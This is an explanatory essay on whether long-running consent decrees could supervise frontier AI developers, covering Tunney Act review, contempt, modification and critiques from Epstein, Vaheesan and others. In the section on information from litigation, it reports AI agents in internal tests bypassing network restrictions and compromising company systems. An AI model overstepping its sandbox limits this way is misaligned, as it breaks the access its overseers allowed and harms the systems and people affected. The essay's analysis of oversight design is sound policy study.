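# Long-running consent decrees as a model for supervising frontier AI developers

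## What a consent decree is and how a court supervises a company

A consent decree is a settlement that the parties to a lawsuit negotiate and a judge enters as an enforceable court order. Usually there is no trial and the defendant admits nothing, but a company that breaks the decree has disobeyed a court, which is more serious than breaking a promise to an opponent. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division obtained its first consent decree in 1906, against the Otis Elevator Company. By the 1950s, 87% of its civil antitrust cases ended this way, and by the 1980s 97% did, according to a history by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright summarised in *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026).

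Most decrees expire with little attention, but a few have kept a company, or most of an industry, under the same court's supervision for generations. ASCAP and BMI, two organizations that license the public performance of songs, still operate under decrees from the 1940s. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (Noti-Victor and Tang, 2024) treats those decrees as a model for supervising other concentrated markets.

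Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a small group. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and these trail by some months. The small number matters because a consent decree binds only the parties to it. If all three American companies signed, the current leaders would be covered, but not a fourth company that caught up next year or a Chinese developer beyond the reach of an American court.

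### From investigation to proposed judgment

A consent decree starts with a plaintiff's allegation that a company broke the law. A judge cannot put a company under supervision just because its industry looks dangerous. In federal antitrust cases the plaintiff is the Justice Department, which does much of its work before going to court. It can issue civil investigative demands, which compel documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the target and third parties. Before its first settlement with Microsoft in the 1990s, the department issued 21 demands, reviewed a million pages and deposed 22 people, including Bill Gates. It then filed the complaint and the agreed decree together.

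That sequence is normal. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that advocates for antitrust enforcement, cites figures showing that the division filed the complaint and decree simultaneously in 78 of the 99 merger challenges it brought to court between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. In these cases the lawsuit mostly formalises a deal that the two sides have already negotiated in private. According to the division's 2008 manual, as summarised in the legal reference text *Consent Decrees*, staff lawyers negotiate under a section chief, and the assistant attorney general who heads the division makes the final decision.

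A recent merger case illustrates the later stages and a failure of the manual's chain of command. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. The government sued to stop the deal a year later. Division staff rejected HPE's settlement offers as inadequate, so HPE appealed to more senior department officials, who settled. The two sides filed their proposed judgment on June 27, 2025, less than two weeks before trial. Under its terms, HPE would sell a business line called Instant On and license some of Juniper's source code to a competitor. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

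### Tunney Act review

When the federal government proposes a consent decree in a civil antitrust case, the proposal must go through public review before a judge can approve it. Congress required this in the Tunney Act of 1974, which is now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, after accusations that the conglomerate ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention in return for a lenient merger settlement. The government must publish the proposal at least 60 days before it takes effect, together with a competitive impact statement that explains the case, the decree's expected effects and the alternatives the government considered. Anyone may comment, and the government must respond publicly. Within ten days of the filing, the defendant must also list its contacts with federal officials about the proposal, except those involving only its lawyers of record and the Justice Department.

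The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest, looking at its effect on competition, its enforcement provisions, its duration, any ambiguity in its terms and its impact on the public. The judge may hear witnesses, appoint a special master (an outside person who assists the court) or let outsiders take part, but the Act does not require any of these steps.

In 2004 Congress amended the Act to reject the view that judges could refuse a settlement only if it made a "mockery of the judicial function". The HPE case was a hard test of how much scrutiny the amended Act provides. The attorneys general of twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened, spent almost three months gathering evidence and exposed two breaches of the disclosure rules. HPE had not disclosed a lobbyist's conversations with Justice Department officials or meetings with CIA and Defense Department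 officials, and the government had told the public that its only alternative was a full trial when it had considered far larger divestitures. The states' expert also put Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1%, so selling it would do little to replace Juniper as a competitor.

Judge P. Casey Pitts agreed that the parties had broken the disclosure rules and that the remedy was only partial, but he approved the decree on August 12, 2026. He reasoned that the government might otherwise lose at trial or drop the case, and the merger would then stand with no conditions. Because a judge cannot make the government litigate, some version of this argument is available for almost any settlement, although it is strongest where the government's case is weak. Legal experts interviewed for the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) wondered whether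 the Act had become a dead letter, which seems a little too strong, since the public comments led the parties to drop a clause restricting whom the licensee could hire from Juniper, and the states' work put the negotiations on the record. But the states supplied most of the scrutiny, and the judge was free to refuse them entry.

The Act applies only to antitrust settlements that the federal government proposes, so it doesn't cover decrees under consumer protection or privacy laws. When the government sued Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, over children's privacy, it filed an agreed order with the complaint on February 27, 2019, and the court entered it on March 27. HPE's decree took more than thirteen months from filing to entry. A decree over an AI developer could follow either process, depending on which law the plaintiff invoked.

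### Life under the order

The Musical.ly order's terms were fairly typical. It barred further breaches of the children's privacy statute, required the company to delete data from accounts of children under 13 and imposed a $5.7 million penalty. The company had to keep compliance records for ten years, and the government could demand sworn reports and interview staff. Merger decrees add procedures for selling assets. HPE must send the government monthly affidavits on its compliance. If it does not sell Instant On promptly, the government will select a trustee, subject to court approval, to run the sale and report every month. Other decrees provide for an outside monitor to check whether the firm obeys, or a technical committee of experts to help the government check compliance with a technical order.

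The court can supervise a company after the case has ended because it retains jurisdiction, the power to interpret, enforce or change its order. In the HPE judgment, for example, the court reserved the power to issue "further orders and directions as may be necessary or appropriate". In practice, judges mostly wait for someone to ask them to act. Government lawyers, the trustee or monitor and the company's own compliance staff supervise the company day to day, and a problem is unlikely to reach the judge unless one of them notices it and chooses to raise it.

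When the parties dispute what a consent decree means, the judge starts with its text. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Armour (1971) that the scope of a decree lies "within its four corners", because the document records a compromise rather than either side's full purposes. If the wording is ambiguous, judges consider the circumstances in which the parties agreed to it, much as they would with a contract. They do not extend the decree to a problem the parties left out. If an AI decree imposed duties on "chatbots" and the company moved its business to software agents that act without a conversation, the judge would have to start by asking whether the word "chatbots" covers those agents.

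Disobeying a consent decree is contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge uses fines or further orders to force compliance or to compensate for the breach. Good faith is no defence, but the party alleging contempt generally has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a clear and unambiguous command, unless the decree sets a different standard of proof. A decree for an AI developer would therefore need specific terms. A judge would have very little to enforce in an order to "test models responsibly", but could check whether the company had obeyed an order to give a named evaluator access to each new model two weeks before release.

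Normally only the parties can bring a contempt motion, which in a federal antitrust case means the Justice Department. A competitor or customer whom the decree was meant to protect cannot enforce it unless the text gives outsiders a role. The music decrees, for example, let a business that wants a licence ask the court to set the fee. Everyone else has weaker options. They can comment during Tunney Act review, ask to intervene, take complaints to the government or bring their own lawsuits. Federal law pauses the time limit on private and state antitrust claims while the government's case is pending and for a year afterwards. But it does not let those plaintiffs use a consent decree entered before any testimony as prima facie evidence that the defendant broke the law.

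The parties can ask the judge to modify a decree, and if they disagree, the side seeking the change must justify it, typically by showing that circumstances have changed. A modification can tighten a decree, as happened with Live Nation, the concert promoter that bought Ticketmaster in 2010. The Justice Department concluded that the company had repeatedly violated or circumvented the behavioural remedies in its 2010 decree, and obtained substantial modifications in 2020. These did not solve the problem, and the department sued again in 2024 after finding still broader misconduct.

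### Why older decrees have no end date

HPE's decree expires after ten years, which is now the usual term, and the government then has four more years to pursue violations that occurred before it expired. Early decrees often had no end date. The Department of Justice said in *Antitrust Division Announces New Streamlined Procedure for Parties* (2014) that it had decided in 1979 that perpetual decrees were not in the public interest, and that it had included sunset provisions in its decrees since then.

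Older judgments plausibly lacked expiry dates because many of them mostly barred conduct that antitrust law already prohibited. A ban on price-fixing has no natural end date, so a lawyer drafting such a ban in 1920 would have had little reason to set one. The Department of Justice later cited this overlap with existing law as a reason to end old judgments, and added that the defendants had probably ceased to exist and the markets had probably changed.

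Ending a perpetual judgment takes work, and for decades few people had much reason to do it. When the Department of Justice (2018) announced plans to clear out old judgments, it counted nearly 1,300 with no end date that were still in force. Candidates for termination included judgments whose defendants had died and judgments covering products no longer made. An end date shifts the burden to whoever wants supervision to continue. Ten years is still a long time to keep technical terms fixed in a field like AI, so the power to modify a decree is at least as important as its end date.

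### Orders that resemble a consent decree

People often use "consent decree" loosely for any long-running order against a company. The kind of order affects who can change it and what happens when the company breaks it.

| Type of order | Who makes it binding | What a breach leads to | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The parties agree and a judge enters it | Contempt of court | About ten years in federal antitrust cases since 1979 |
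| Litigated judgment | A judge imposes it after trial | Contempt of court | The judge decides |
| Federal Trade Commission order | The commission finalises it, often by agreement | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | Often 20 years |
| Private contract | The parties alone | A lawsuit for breach, usually for money | The parties decide |

A litigated judgment can create the same supervision as a decree, with reports, monitors and retained jurisdiction, without the company's agreement. It doesn't need Tunney Act review because there is no settlement. Later private plaintiffs can also use a final judgment that the defendant broke antitrust law as prima facie evidence, which they can't do with an early settlement. One lawsuit can produce both a decree and a litigated judgment. The Justice Department settled its 2024 case against Live Nation, but most of the states suing alongside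 it refused to join the settlement and went to trial. In April 2026 the jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolised the market for large amphitheatres, and any order the states win based on that verdict will be a litigated judgment. The federal settlement was still under Tunney Act review in September, when the American Antitrust Institute filed its objections.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection as well as antitrust law, can settle a case without a judge. It accepts an agreement provisionally, takes public comment for 30 days and then finalises, changes or withdraws it. It used this procedure against Cox Media Group over a fake AI "listening" service for advertisers, proposing 20-year orders in May 2026 and finalising them in August. The FTC can also sue in court, and those cases end in stipulated orders that a judge signs. Rijo gives the example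 of Facebook, which violated a 2012 FTC order and paid $5 billion under a stipulated order that a court approved in 2020. A company can therefore pass from agency to court supervision over the same conduct.

A private contract is the weakest of the four oversight tools. If two companies settle a lawsuit by contract and the judge dismisses the case, a federal court ordinarily keeps no power over the deal unless the judge expressly retains jurisdiction or writes the settlement's terms into the dismissal order. Otherwise, the injured side has to file a new suit, and contempt is unavailable until the other side violates a court order.

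### A fixed rule, a standing agency or a standing court

A legislature can provide for continuing supervision by creating an agency with lasting powers. The FTC, created by a 1914 statute, supervises named companies for twenty years at a time. It is therefore unfair to contrast rigid statutes that soon go out of date with court orders that a judge can adjust as the technology changes, as arguments for court supervision often do. The important distinction is between one-off regulation, which fixes a rule or intervention and leaves it, and standing supervision, in which an agency or a court can keep issuing new directions to a named firm.

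Noti-Victor and Tang draw roughly this distinction in their work on music and publishing, contrasting discrete interventions, such as blocking a merger, with supervising a market until supervision is no longer necessary. They think the "brute yes/no approach" suits concentrated copyright markets badly. Their case against one-off interventions is stronger than their case for making a court the supervisor. They are open to a similar approach through copyright's own regulatory system, though they think antitrust is probably the better route for now.

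An advocate of a decree for AI developers has to show both that continuing oversight is better than a fixed rule and that a court would provide it better than an agency. The speed of change in AI supports the first claim, but it supports the second much less, because an agency can revise its directions too. A court can act only on a case that someone brings, against the companies in that case, within the terms of the order. If Congress gives it the powers, an agency can open its own inquiries, hire specialists and write rules that also cover companies that enter the market later. A court's main practical advantage is that it already exists. A plaintiff with a good claim against a frontier developer could seek an order now under existing federal law, while a new AI agency would have to wait for a statute.

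## The case for standing supervision by a court

The best-known defence of judges as long-term supervisors draws mainly on cases about schools, workplaces and prisons. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, the Harvard law professor Chayes (1976) argued that federal trial judges were handling a new kind of case that didn't fit the usual picture of a lawsuit. In these cases, the plaintiff complains about how a public policy is working, many people outside the courtroom have a stake, and the "centerpiece" is a decree that governs future conduct. The parties negotiate most of its terms, and the judge stays involved to administer it. One of his examples was the ASCAP decree. In the usual picture, two private parties dispute a past event, the judge decides who was right, the loser pays and the court's involvement ends.

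Hamilton and Till (1940), in *Antitrust*, had already examined decrees against companies, of which there were then 142. Walton Hamilton taught law at Yale, and Irene Till was an economist on a federal inquiry into economic concentration. They saw great promise in decrees but thought the Justice Department had used them poorly. A decree, in their view, lets people design rules for an industry together without first framing every problem as an issue for trial. They supported standing supervision, but they wanted an independent agency to write and oversee the decrees, and a specialist industrial court, rather than ordinary federal judges, to review the agency's work.

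Noti-Victor and Tang, who would extend the music decrees to other copyright markets, are more willing to rely on ordinary judges. After a court blocked Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster in 2022, they suggested that it might have been better to allow the merger and let a judge set licensing terms whenever negotiations failed.

None of these authors was writing about AI developers, so the case for placing one under a decree has to combine their arguments, which rest on quite different assumptions.

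### Terms fitted to one company

A statute usually covers a whole category of companies, while lawyers can tailor a decree to one company's business. Chayes counted this among the advantages of courts, where a judge applies a broad national policy to a limited situation and then adjusts the terms with experience. Noti-Victor and Tang contrast the music decrees with copyright's compulsory licences, which let anyone use certain works for a government-set fee. Those licences put large record companies and small independent labels under the same rates, whereas the decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI.

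Defenders of supervision make a similar point about digital monopolies. If a company kept its monopoly through contracts and default settings, an order governing them addresses the problem directly, while a break-up might also destroy features that customers like. The judge in the Google search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser for roughly this reason.

Terms tailored to a company are only as good as the drafter's understanding of it. Chayes noted that judges often ask the defendant to help write the decree, because nobody else may have the necessary technical knowledge. Hamilton and Till were harsher, describing government trial lawyers who arrived with a superficial grasp of the industry and had to ask its executives for guidance. A company can therefore easily end up tailoring its own decree.

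A decree against one company also leaves its rivals unrestricted. Hamilton and Till warned that a decree covering only half an industry puts the companies bound by it at a disadvantage. Noti-Victor and Tang reply that ASCAP and BMI still have about 85% of their market after eight decades, despite competition from SESAC and GMR, which are not under decrees. They also suspect that the threat of a similar decree restrains those two. This is decent evidence about music, but it probably doesn't carry over to AI, because a rival would need decades to build a comparable song catalogue, while an AI developer can lose a technical lead in months.

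### Information from litigation

Chayes doubted the common assumption that agencies gather information better than courts do. Each side in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to find facts that help its case, the other side can challenge them, and the judge can appoint experts to evaluate the evidence. A decree can then keep the company's files open to the government. Hamilton and Till reported that then-recent decrees gave the Justice Department access to all of a company's books and records, which it had previously needed a grand jury and subpoenas to obtain.

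Much of the evidence about how an AI model behaves is inside the company that built it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents in internal tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In June, a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the traffic logs, but OpenAI's opponent in the case would have had to know to ask for them, and then work out what the company's own engineers had missed.

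If the parties settle and file the complaint and the decree on the same day, they also skip discovery, the stage at which each side uses the court's powers to get evidence from the other. Hamilton and Till complained that these settlement negotiations happened in private and left no public record. The argument from disclosure is therefore much stronger for a litigated judgment, or for a settlement reached late in a hard-fought case.

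### Contempt behind each promise

Chayes argues that an order backed by contempt constrains a company more than the risk of paying damages later, because it prohibits the conduct now. Even if the order is mistaken, the company has to obey it until a court changes it. An AI developer that thought a judge had wrongly halted a release would have to keep the model off the market while it appealed. A developer that had only made a voluntary safety commitment could decide for itself that the commitment no longer applied.

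But Hamilton and Till found only five contempt proceedings in the first 34 years of consent decrees, and the one against the National Cash Register Company shows how ineffective they could be. A 1916 decree barred the company from intimidating competitors, spying on them and stealing their secrets. Complaints began almost immediately, but the government did not act until 1925, and then it charged 92 sales agents and no executives. The only penalty was a $2,000 fine for one salesman in 1928. Three years later, the court modified the decree to let the company buy Remington Cash Register, the competitor that had pushed hardest for enforcement.

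Hamilton and Till blamed this weakness on a department that treated each decree as a way of closing a case and had nobody to follow up, not on decrees themselves. Agencies can fail in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. The threat of contempt is useful only if someone with enough staff and determination is watching the company.

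### Bargaining with a judge in the background

A supervising judge can affect a dispute without deciding it. Chayes observed that if the parties cannot agree on a term, they have to leave it to the court, "a recourse that is always chancy", so both have a reason to compromise. The side making demands has another reason, because a company is likely to carry out terms it accepted more faithfully than terms a judge imposed.

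Noti-Victor and Tang think the music decrees largely work this way. They examined every rate dispute brought under the two decrees and concluded that going to court was a last resort. They contrast this with the Copyright Royalty Board, an administrative panel that sets some music fees for a whole industry every five years. One of its proceedings lasted so long that the next one began before the final rates were out.

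However, a low number of disputes could mean either that the prospect of a ruling produces fair deals or that many small licensees cannot afford to litigate. Bargaining also works best when both sides fear the ruling and neither gains much from delay. An AI developer might gain a great deal from delay if it could keep selling a model while the court considered whether the model was safe.

A music fee is also unusually easy to bargain over. The judge can choose a figure between the two offers, and a mistake costs one side money. A dispute over whether to release a potentially dangerous model may have no sensible midpoint, though the parties could still bargain over the conditions of release, such as how long outside evaluators have to test the model or which customers receive it first.

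### A judge with life tenure

Federal judges hold office for life, so neither a company nor a president can dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. Chayes thought judges' independence made them harder to capture than agency officials. He added that they handle many subjects and that cases reach them fairly randomly, so a single industry has little chance to cultivate them.

Noti-Victor and Tang consider the contrast with Congress more important. Following other scholars, they argue that copyright statutes are largely deals that industries negotiate among themselves and Congress enacts with few changes. The music decrees have been comparatively stable, whereas Congress created a compulsory licence for internet radio in 1995 and then had to pass five more laws to deal with its problems, partly because the regulated companies kept lobbying for changes.

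Some of this protection disappears when supervision lasts for decades. A judge who oversaw one AI developer for twenty years would no longer encounter that company only by chance, and would hear from many of the same lawyers and experts repeatedly. Life tenure also protects only the judge, while political appointees at the Justice Department decide whether to enforce a federal antitrust decree or ask the judge to relax it. In the HPE case, they overrode their own staff.

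Chayes worried about whether a judge could remain disinterested while becoming a visible part of the political process. He called his own list of the courts' advantages "admittedly one-sided" and described the results of court-ordered school desegregation as mixed at best.

How well court supervision works also depends on the judge. Noti-Victor and Tang praise the judges who handled the music disputes, but admit that nobody can count on getting a thoughtful judge. They therefore propose that future decrees include criteria for weighing the interests of copyright owners, licensees and the public. An AI decree would need similar criteria, since a judge has no obvious way to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

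### Acting without a new statute

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, never mentioned consent decrees. Hamilton and Till explain that government lawyers developed them from the ordinary practice of settling lawsuits. That origin makes them attractive to anyone who doubts that Congress will act on AI soon. Noti-Victor and Tang add that a decree based on a general law can adapt well. The music decrees originally dealt with users such as radio stations and restaurants and now also cover streaming services, while the compulsory licences tend to cover only the technologies Congress had in mind.

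The order still needs a basis in existing law. In Rizzo v. Goode (1976), a trial judge found that police brutality in Philadelphia went beyond isolated incidents and told the city to create a better complaints procedure, which the police and the plaintiffs then negotiated. The Supreme Court struck it down, partly because 19 incidents did not show that the officials being sued had adopted or approved a policy of abuse. Chayes thought the decision was wrong. But a plaintiff who proved a few dangerous incidents at an AI developer, and then asked a judge to supervise all of its training, could face much the same objection.

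The developer's consent would make this easier, because a company can agree to more than its opponent could win at trial. Hamilton and Till thought one of a decree's main strengths was that it can reach conduct prosecutors could never prove was illegal. They also thought executives would accept such terms only under pressure. The five largest American meatpackers agreed in 1920, under the threat of federal regulation, to sell their stockyards and leave many other food businesses. Two of them, Swift and Armour, later spent years trying to overturn the decree, and Swift's stake in a canning company was not sold until 1939. Supporters of an AI decree offer it as a way to act without Congress, but a credible threat of legislation might be what persuades a developer to sign.

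### Assembling a decree for an AI developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor that could supply much of the content of an AI decree, although they are not proposing court supervision. They want an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as an employee and with funding from a pool to which all the participating developers contribute. The team could stop three kinds of action:

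- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment

A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish who holds which powers, how long they take to build and check each model, and what checks they must finish before the next major step. A contract would later give the supervisor the power to stop the developer, and a statute would eventually make the arrangement permanent. They concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country.

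A decree could offer a middle option between the contract and the statute. If a developer accepted this kind of supervisor in a settlement, it could not leave by giving notice, but would have to persuade a judge to modify the order. Ignoring a valid stop would be contempt. The team, not the judge, would evaluate models, and the court would hear disputes about access or about whether a stop was justified. A full-time team would also provide the follow-up that was missing in the National Cash Register case.

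Rivals not bound by a decree remain a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the stops on training and release until a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Antitrust lawyers tried something similar in 1938, when Ford and Chrysler accepted decrees about car finance that depended on the government winning its case against General Motors. Hamilton and Till reported that the central part of those decrees was still not in effect in September 1940, partly because everyone was waiting for that case to be decided. A two-year delay would be a serious drawback in AI.

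Noti-Victor and Tang also warn that their argument may not extend beyond copyright. Copyright law rests on the premise that an unregulated market will produce too few creative works, which gives a judge a public purpose to consider when setting a fee. One could similarly argue that an unregulated market will produce too little AI safety, since a developer does not bear all the harm from an accident its model causes. But the music decrees rest on antitrust law, which directs judges to protect competition and gives them little guidance about accidents. Such decrees therefore transfer most easily to disputes about whether an AI developer must give rivals access to its technology or data on fair terms. The judge in the Google search case has already applied parts of his order to Google's generative AI products. A power to halt a dangerous training run would probably have to rest on a different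 legal claim.

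## The case against: freer markets, break-ups or legislation

Some critics of long court supervision would leave companies mostly to the market, some would break up the dominant ones, and others want legislatures and expert bodies to write rules for a whole industry. Their objections often conflict, since some think a decree restricts a company too much and others think it does so too little.

### Leaving more to the market

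Richard Epstein's *Antitrust Consent Decrees in Theory and Practice* (2007) studies five long antitrust battles and argues for less intervention. Epstein is a law professor who doubts that most cases against single dominant firms do much good, and he wrote the book with funding from Microsoft, the defendant in one of the five. *Structural Remedies in Section 2 Cases*, which he wrote for a federal hearing that year, condenses the book into a few rules. He argues that a decree should fix the violation and leave lawful conduct alone. It should usually last five years or less, because the company has to compete under restrictions that don't apply to its rivals. He thinks a court should order a break-up only in extraordinary circumstances.

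His example of overreach is the meatpackers' decree, which kept the companies out of wholesale and retail markets where they had no monopoly. Chain stores supported it because it protected them from new competitors. Hamilton and Till had complained that the meatpackers resisted the decree for years, whereas Epstein complains that it went on restricting them long after the market had changed. Both accounts could be accurate, since the government may enforce a decree too weakly while its terms matter and then keep it in force when they no longer do.

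Courts struck exclusive clauses from United Shoe Machinery's contracts, but its market share barely moved. Epstein thinks most customers preferred to deal with one supplier, even at a somewhat higher price. If so, the conduct rules had little to fix, and the break-up that followed in 1968 destroyed an efficient company. Epstein also faults Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the break-up of AT&T's telephone system, for not realising how fast technology would change, though not for failing to predict the particular technology that made the decree obsolete. A judge supervising an AI developer would have little excuse for not expecting rapid change.

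Mossoff, Osenga and colleagues make a similar case against the music decrees in *De-Regulating the Songwriting Business* (2019), a Federalist Society paper. Music publishers wanted to negotiate directly with a handful of streaming services while ASCAP and BMI kept licensing thousands of radio stations and restaurants. A court ruled that the publishers had to be "all in" or "all out", because the decree required ASCAP to offer its whole catalogue to every licensee. Mossoff and colleagues concede that this was an understandable reading of the text. That makes the example more worrying, because it suggests that a judge can apply a decree properly and still stop an industry from trying a new business model.

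The U.S. Supreme Court gave some legal weight to doubts about judges as regulators in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors. In late 1999 the competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their customers' orders unfilled. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the state regulator investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors then sued under the Sherman Act and asked for a court order requiring equal treatment.

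The justices rejected the antitrust claim. They wrote that forced sharing makes judges act as "central planners" who must identify the right price, quantity and other terms, a role "for which they are ill suited". Disputes about network access would be technical, extremely numerous and constantly changing, and resolving them would take "continuing supervision of a highly detailed decree". They also endorsed the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's view that courts should not attempt a remedy that requires "the day-to-day controls characteristic of a regulatory agency".

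This is a problem for extending the music decrees to AI, because their most natural use there would be to give rivals access to a developer's technology or data, which is the kind of forced access the Supreme Court warned about. The Court also treated agreements among competitors as more suspect than the conduct of a single company. ASCAP and BMI pool the works of many competing songwriters, whereas an AI developer that refuses to share its own model is acting alone.

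Supporters of supervision can draw a decent reply from the same opinion. The justices stressed that two regulators were already policing Verizon effectively, and added that where no regulator does this job, the benefits of antitrust "are worth its sometimes considerable disadvantages". Nobody regulates access to frontier models the way the FCC regulated access to telephone networks. The case was also about whether Verizon had broken antitrust law, not how a court should supervise a company that had broken it or agreed to a decree. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read the opinion as barring every antitrust claim for access.

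To prevent decrees from lasting too long, drafters can adopt something close to Epstein's five-year limit and still keep supervision. Epstein also accepts some conduct rules. He preferred the Microsoft decree to the AT&T and United Shoe break-ups, although Microsoft's funding is a reason to discount that judgment a little. The Microsoft decree made the company let other firms' software connect to its own.

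Under the music decrees, a court has also restrained the government. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that ASCAP and BMI could no longer license a partial share of a song, which would have disrupted licensing for songs whose writers belonged to different organizations. BMI challenged this reading of its decree and won within weeks, then won again on appeal in December 2017. Mossoff and colleagues consider the episode wasted effort that merely preserved the status quo. But a company worried about an overreaching regulator might value having a judge who can overrule it.

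### Breaking the company up

Sandeep Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that courts leave lawbreakers with too much power. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that filed briefs supporting the government against Google. Two federal judges found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, and both declined to make it sell anything. In his view, the judges identified the tools Google had used against its competitors and then let Google keep them.

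His argument is clearest in the advertising case. Google owns AdX, an exchange on which websites sell advertising space, and DFP, the software they use to manage it. Google gave websites access to AdX only if they used DFP. A judge can forbid that arrangement, but Google would still own both products and profit from using one to favour the other. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and 17 states asked for a sale on these grounds, and that Google had created dozens of policies to handicap competitors and manipulate advertising auctions.

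A company with that much control can probably invent new policies faster than a court can ban the old ones, and Live Nation's record under its 2010 decree is a good example. A sale removes the company's reason to cheat, so in principle nobody has to keep watching. Some precedent also supports Vaheesan. The Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy, and has held that hardship to the defendant is not a reason to deny the government an effective remedy.

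Part of Vaheesan's criticism, though, concerns a behavioural remedy. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The judge in the search case refused to ban such payments, partly because he thought competition from AI products was already threatening Google's monopoly. Vaheesan is sceptical of that threat. A tougher behavioural remedy would have met some of his objection, and the dispute was as much about how AI would affect Google's monopoly as about break-ups.

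Defenders of conduct rules think he sets the wrong test. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the search judgment could succeed even if Google stays dominant. The judgment limits Google's default contracts to one year and makes it share search data with qualified competitors, so a better measure might be whether those competitors can improve their products. Eleven former antitrust officials from Republican and Democratic administrations also urged "great caution" about forced sales, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. They would require a significant causal connection between the assets to be sold and the company's ability to keep its monopoly. The judge in the advertising case thought a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke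 antitrust law*.

A break-up does not always end court supervision either, because the court may have to supervise the pieces instead of the original company. Judge Greene spent years supervising AT&T's break-up, at what Epstein calls astronomical administrative cost.

The effect of breaking up an AI company depends largely on what the court separates. A judge could order the company to sell a cloud computing business or a browser that it used to shut out rival AI developers. Dividing the part that builds frontier models is harder, because both halves would want the same researchers and the same model. A court could give each half a copy of the model, but this would turn one frontier developer into two. That might well lower prices, but it could easily be bad for safety, because there would be another company to watch and more pressure on each to release its next model first. Vaheesan's argument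 is about companies that exclude competitors, and it gives little reason to expect that smaller AI developers would have fewer accidents.

### Leaving the rules to legislatures and expert bodies

*Free from Decree* (City Journal, 2009), by the law professors Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, restates the argument of their book *Democracy by Decree* (2003) about court orders against state and city governments. Typically an advocacy group sues, the officials in office negotiate terms with its lawyers, and a judge signs the result, which then binds later mayors and governors. In 2009, New York City was still under three decrees more than 30 years old, covering special education, public housing and the Rikers Island jail. Sandler and Schoenbrod think the plaintiffs' lawyers and judges had become attached to these decrees and the power that came with them.

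The U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Flores* (2009) cited their book and adopted much of its argument. Families in the border town of Nogales had sued Arizona in 1992 over its teaching of children who were learning English. In 2000 a federal judge ruled that the state's funding for this teaching was arbitrary, and later extended the order to the whole state. When the legislature missed a deadline, the judge imposed fines that started at $500,000 a day and could rise to $2 million. The state had run up more than $20 million in fines by the time the legislature passed a funding bill in 2006, and the judge found that bill inadequate.

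The Supreme Court held, by a 5–4 vote, that the lower courts had looked at whether Arizona had spent the money when they should have asked whether it was now obeying the underlying statute by other means, such as new teaching methods. The majority also noted that some state officials seemed happy to be under the order. The attorney general had not appealed the original judgment, and the governor, who had vetoed three earlier bills, wanted the dispute back before the judge. Quoting Sandler and Schoenbrod, the majority observed that officials in such cases often "win by losing", because a court order can get them money that the legislature would not vote for. Such orders can also "improperly deprive future officials" of powers that voters elected them to use.

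Arizona's case involved a litigated judgment against a government, so it applies only loosely to an AI developer. The developer is not elected, and a decree against it would not take control of a state's budget away from voters. Even for governments, the ruling's reach is uncertain. Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* describes lower courts disagreeing about whether it covers consent decrees at all.

But the worry about convenient bargains does apply to AI developers. Political appointees at the Justice Department could agree to terms that Congress had declined to enact, and a developer might sign a mild decree to reduce pressure for a stricter law. Malone and Sidak, in *Should Antitrust Consent Decrees Regulate Post-Merger Pricing?*, make a related objection to merger decrees that set prices. They argue that regulating prices is a legislative power, and that the government does not acquire it just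 because companies are willing to sign.

Supporters can answer that Congress always has the final say. It replaced the AT&T decree with a statute in 1996, and more recently it required that it be notified before anyone ends the music decrees, which suggests that it knows about them and has chosen to leave them in place. This is a good answer to the charge that decrees lock out elected officials, but a weaker one to the charge that decrees let those officials avoid a decision.

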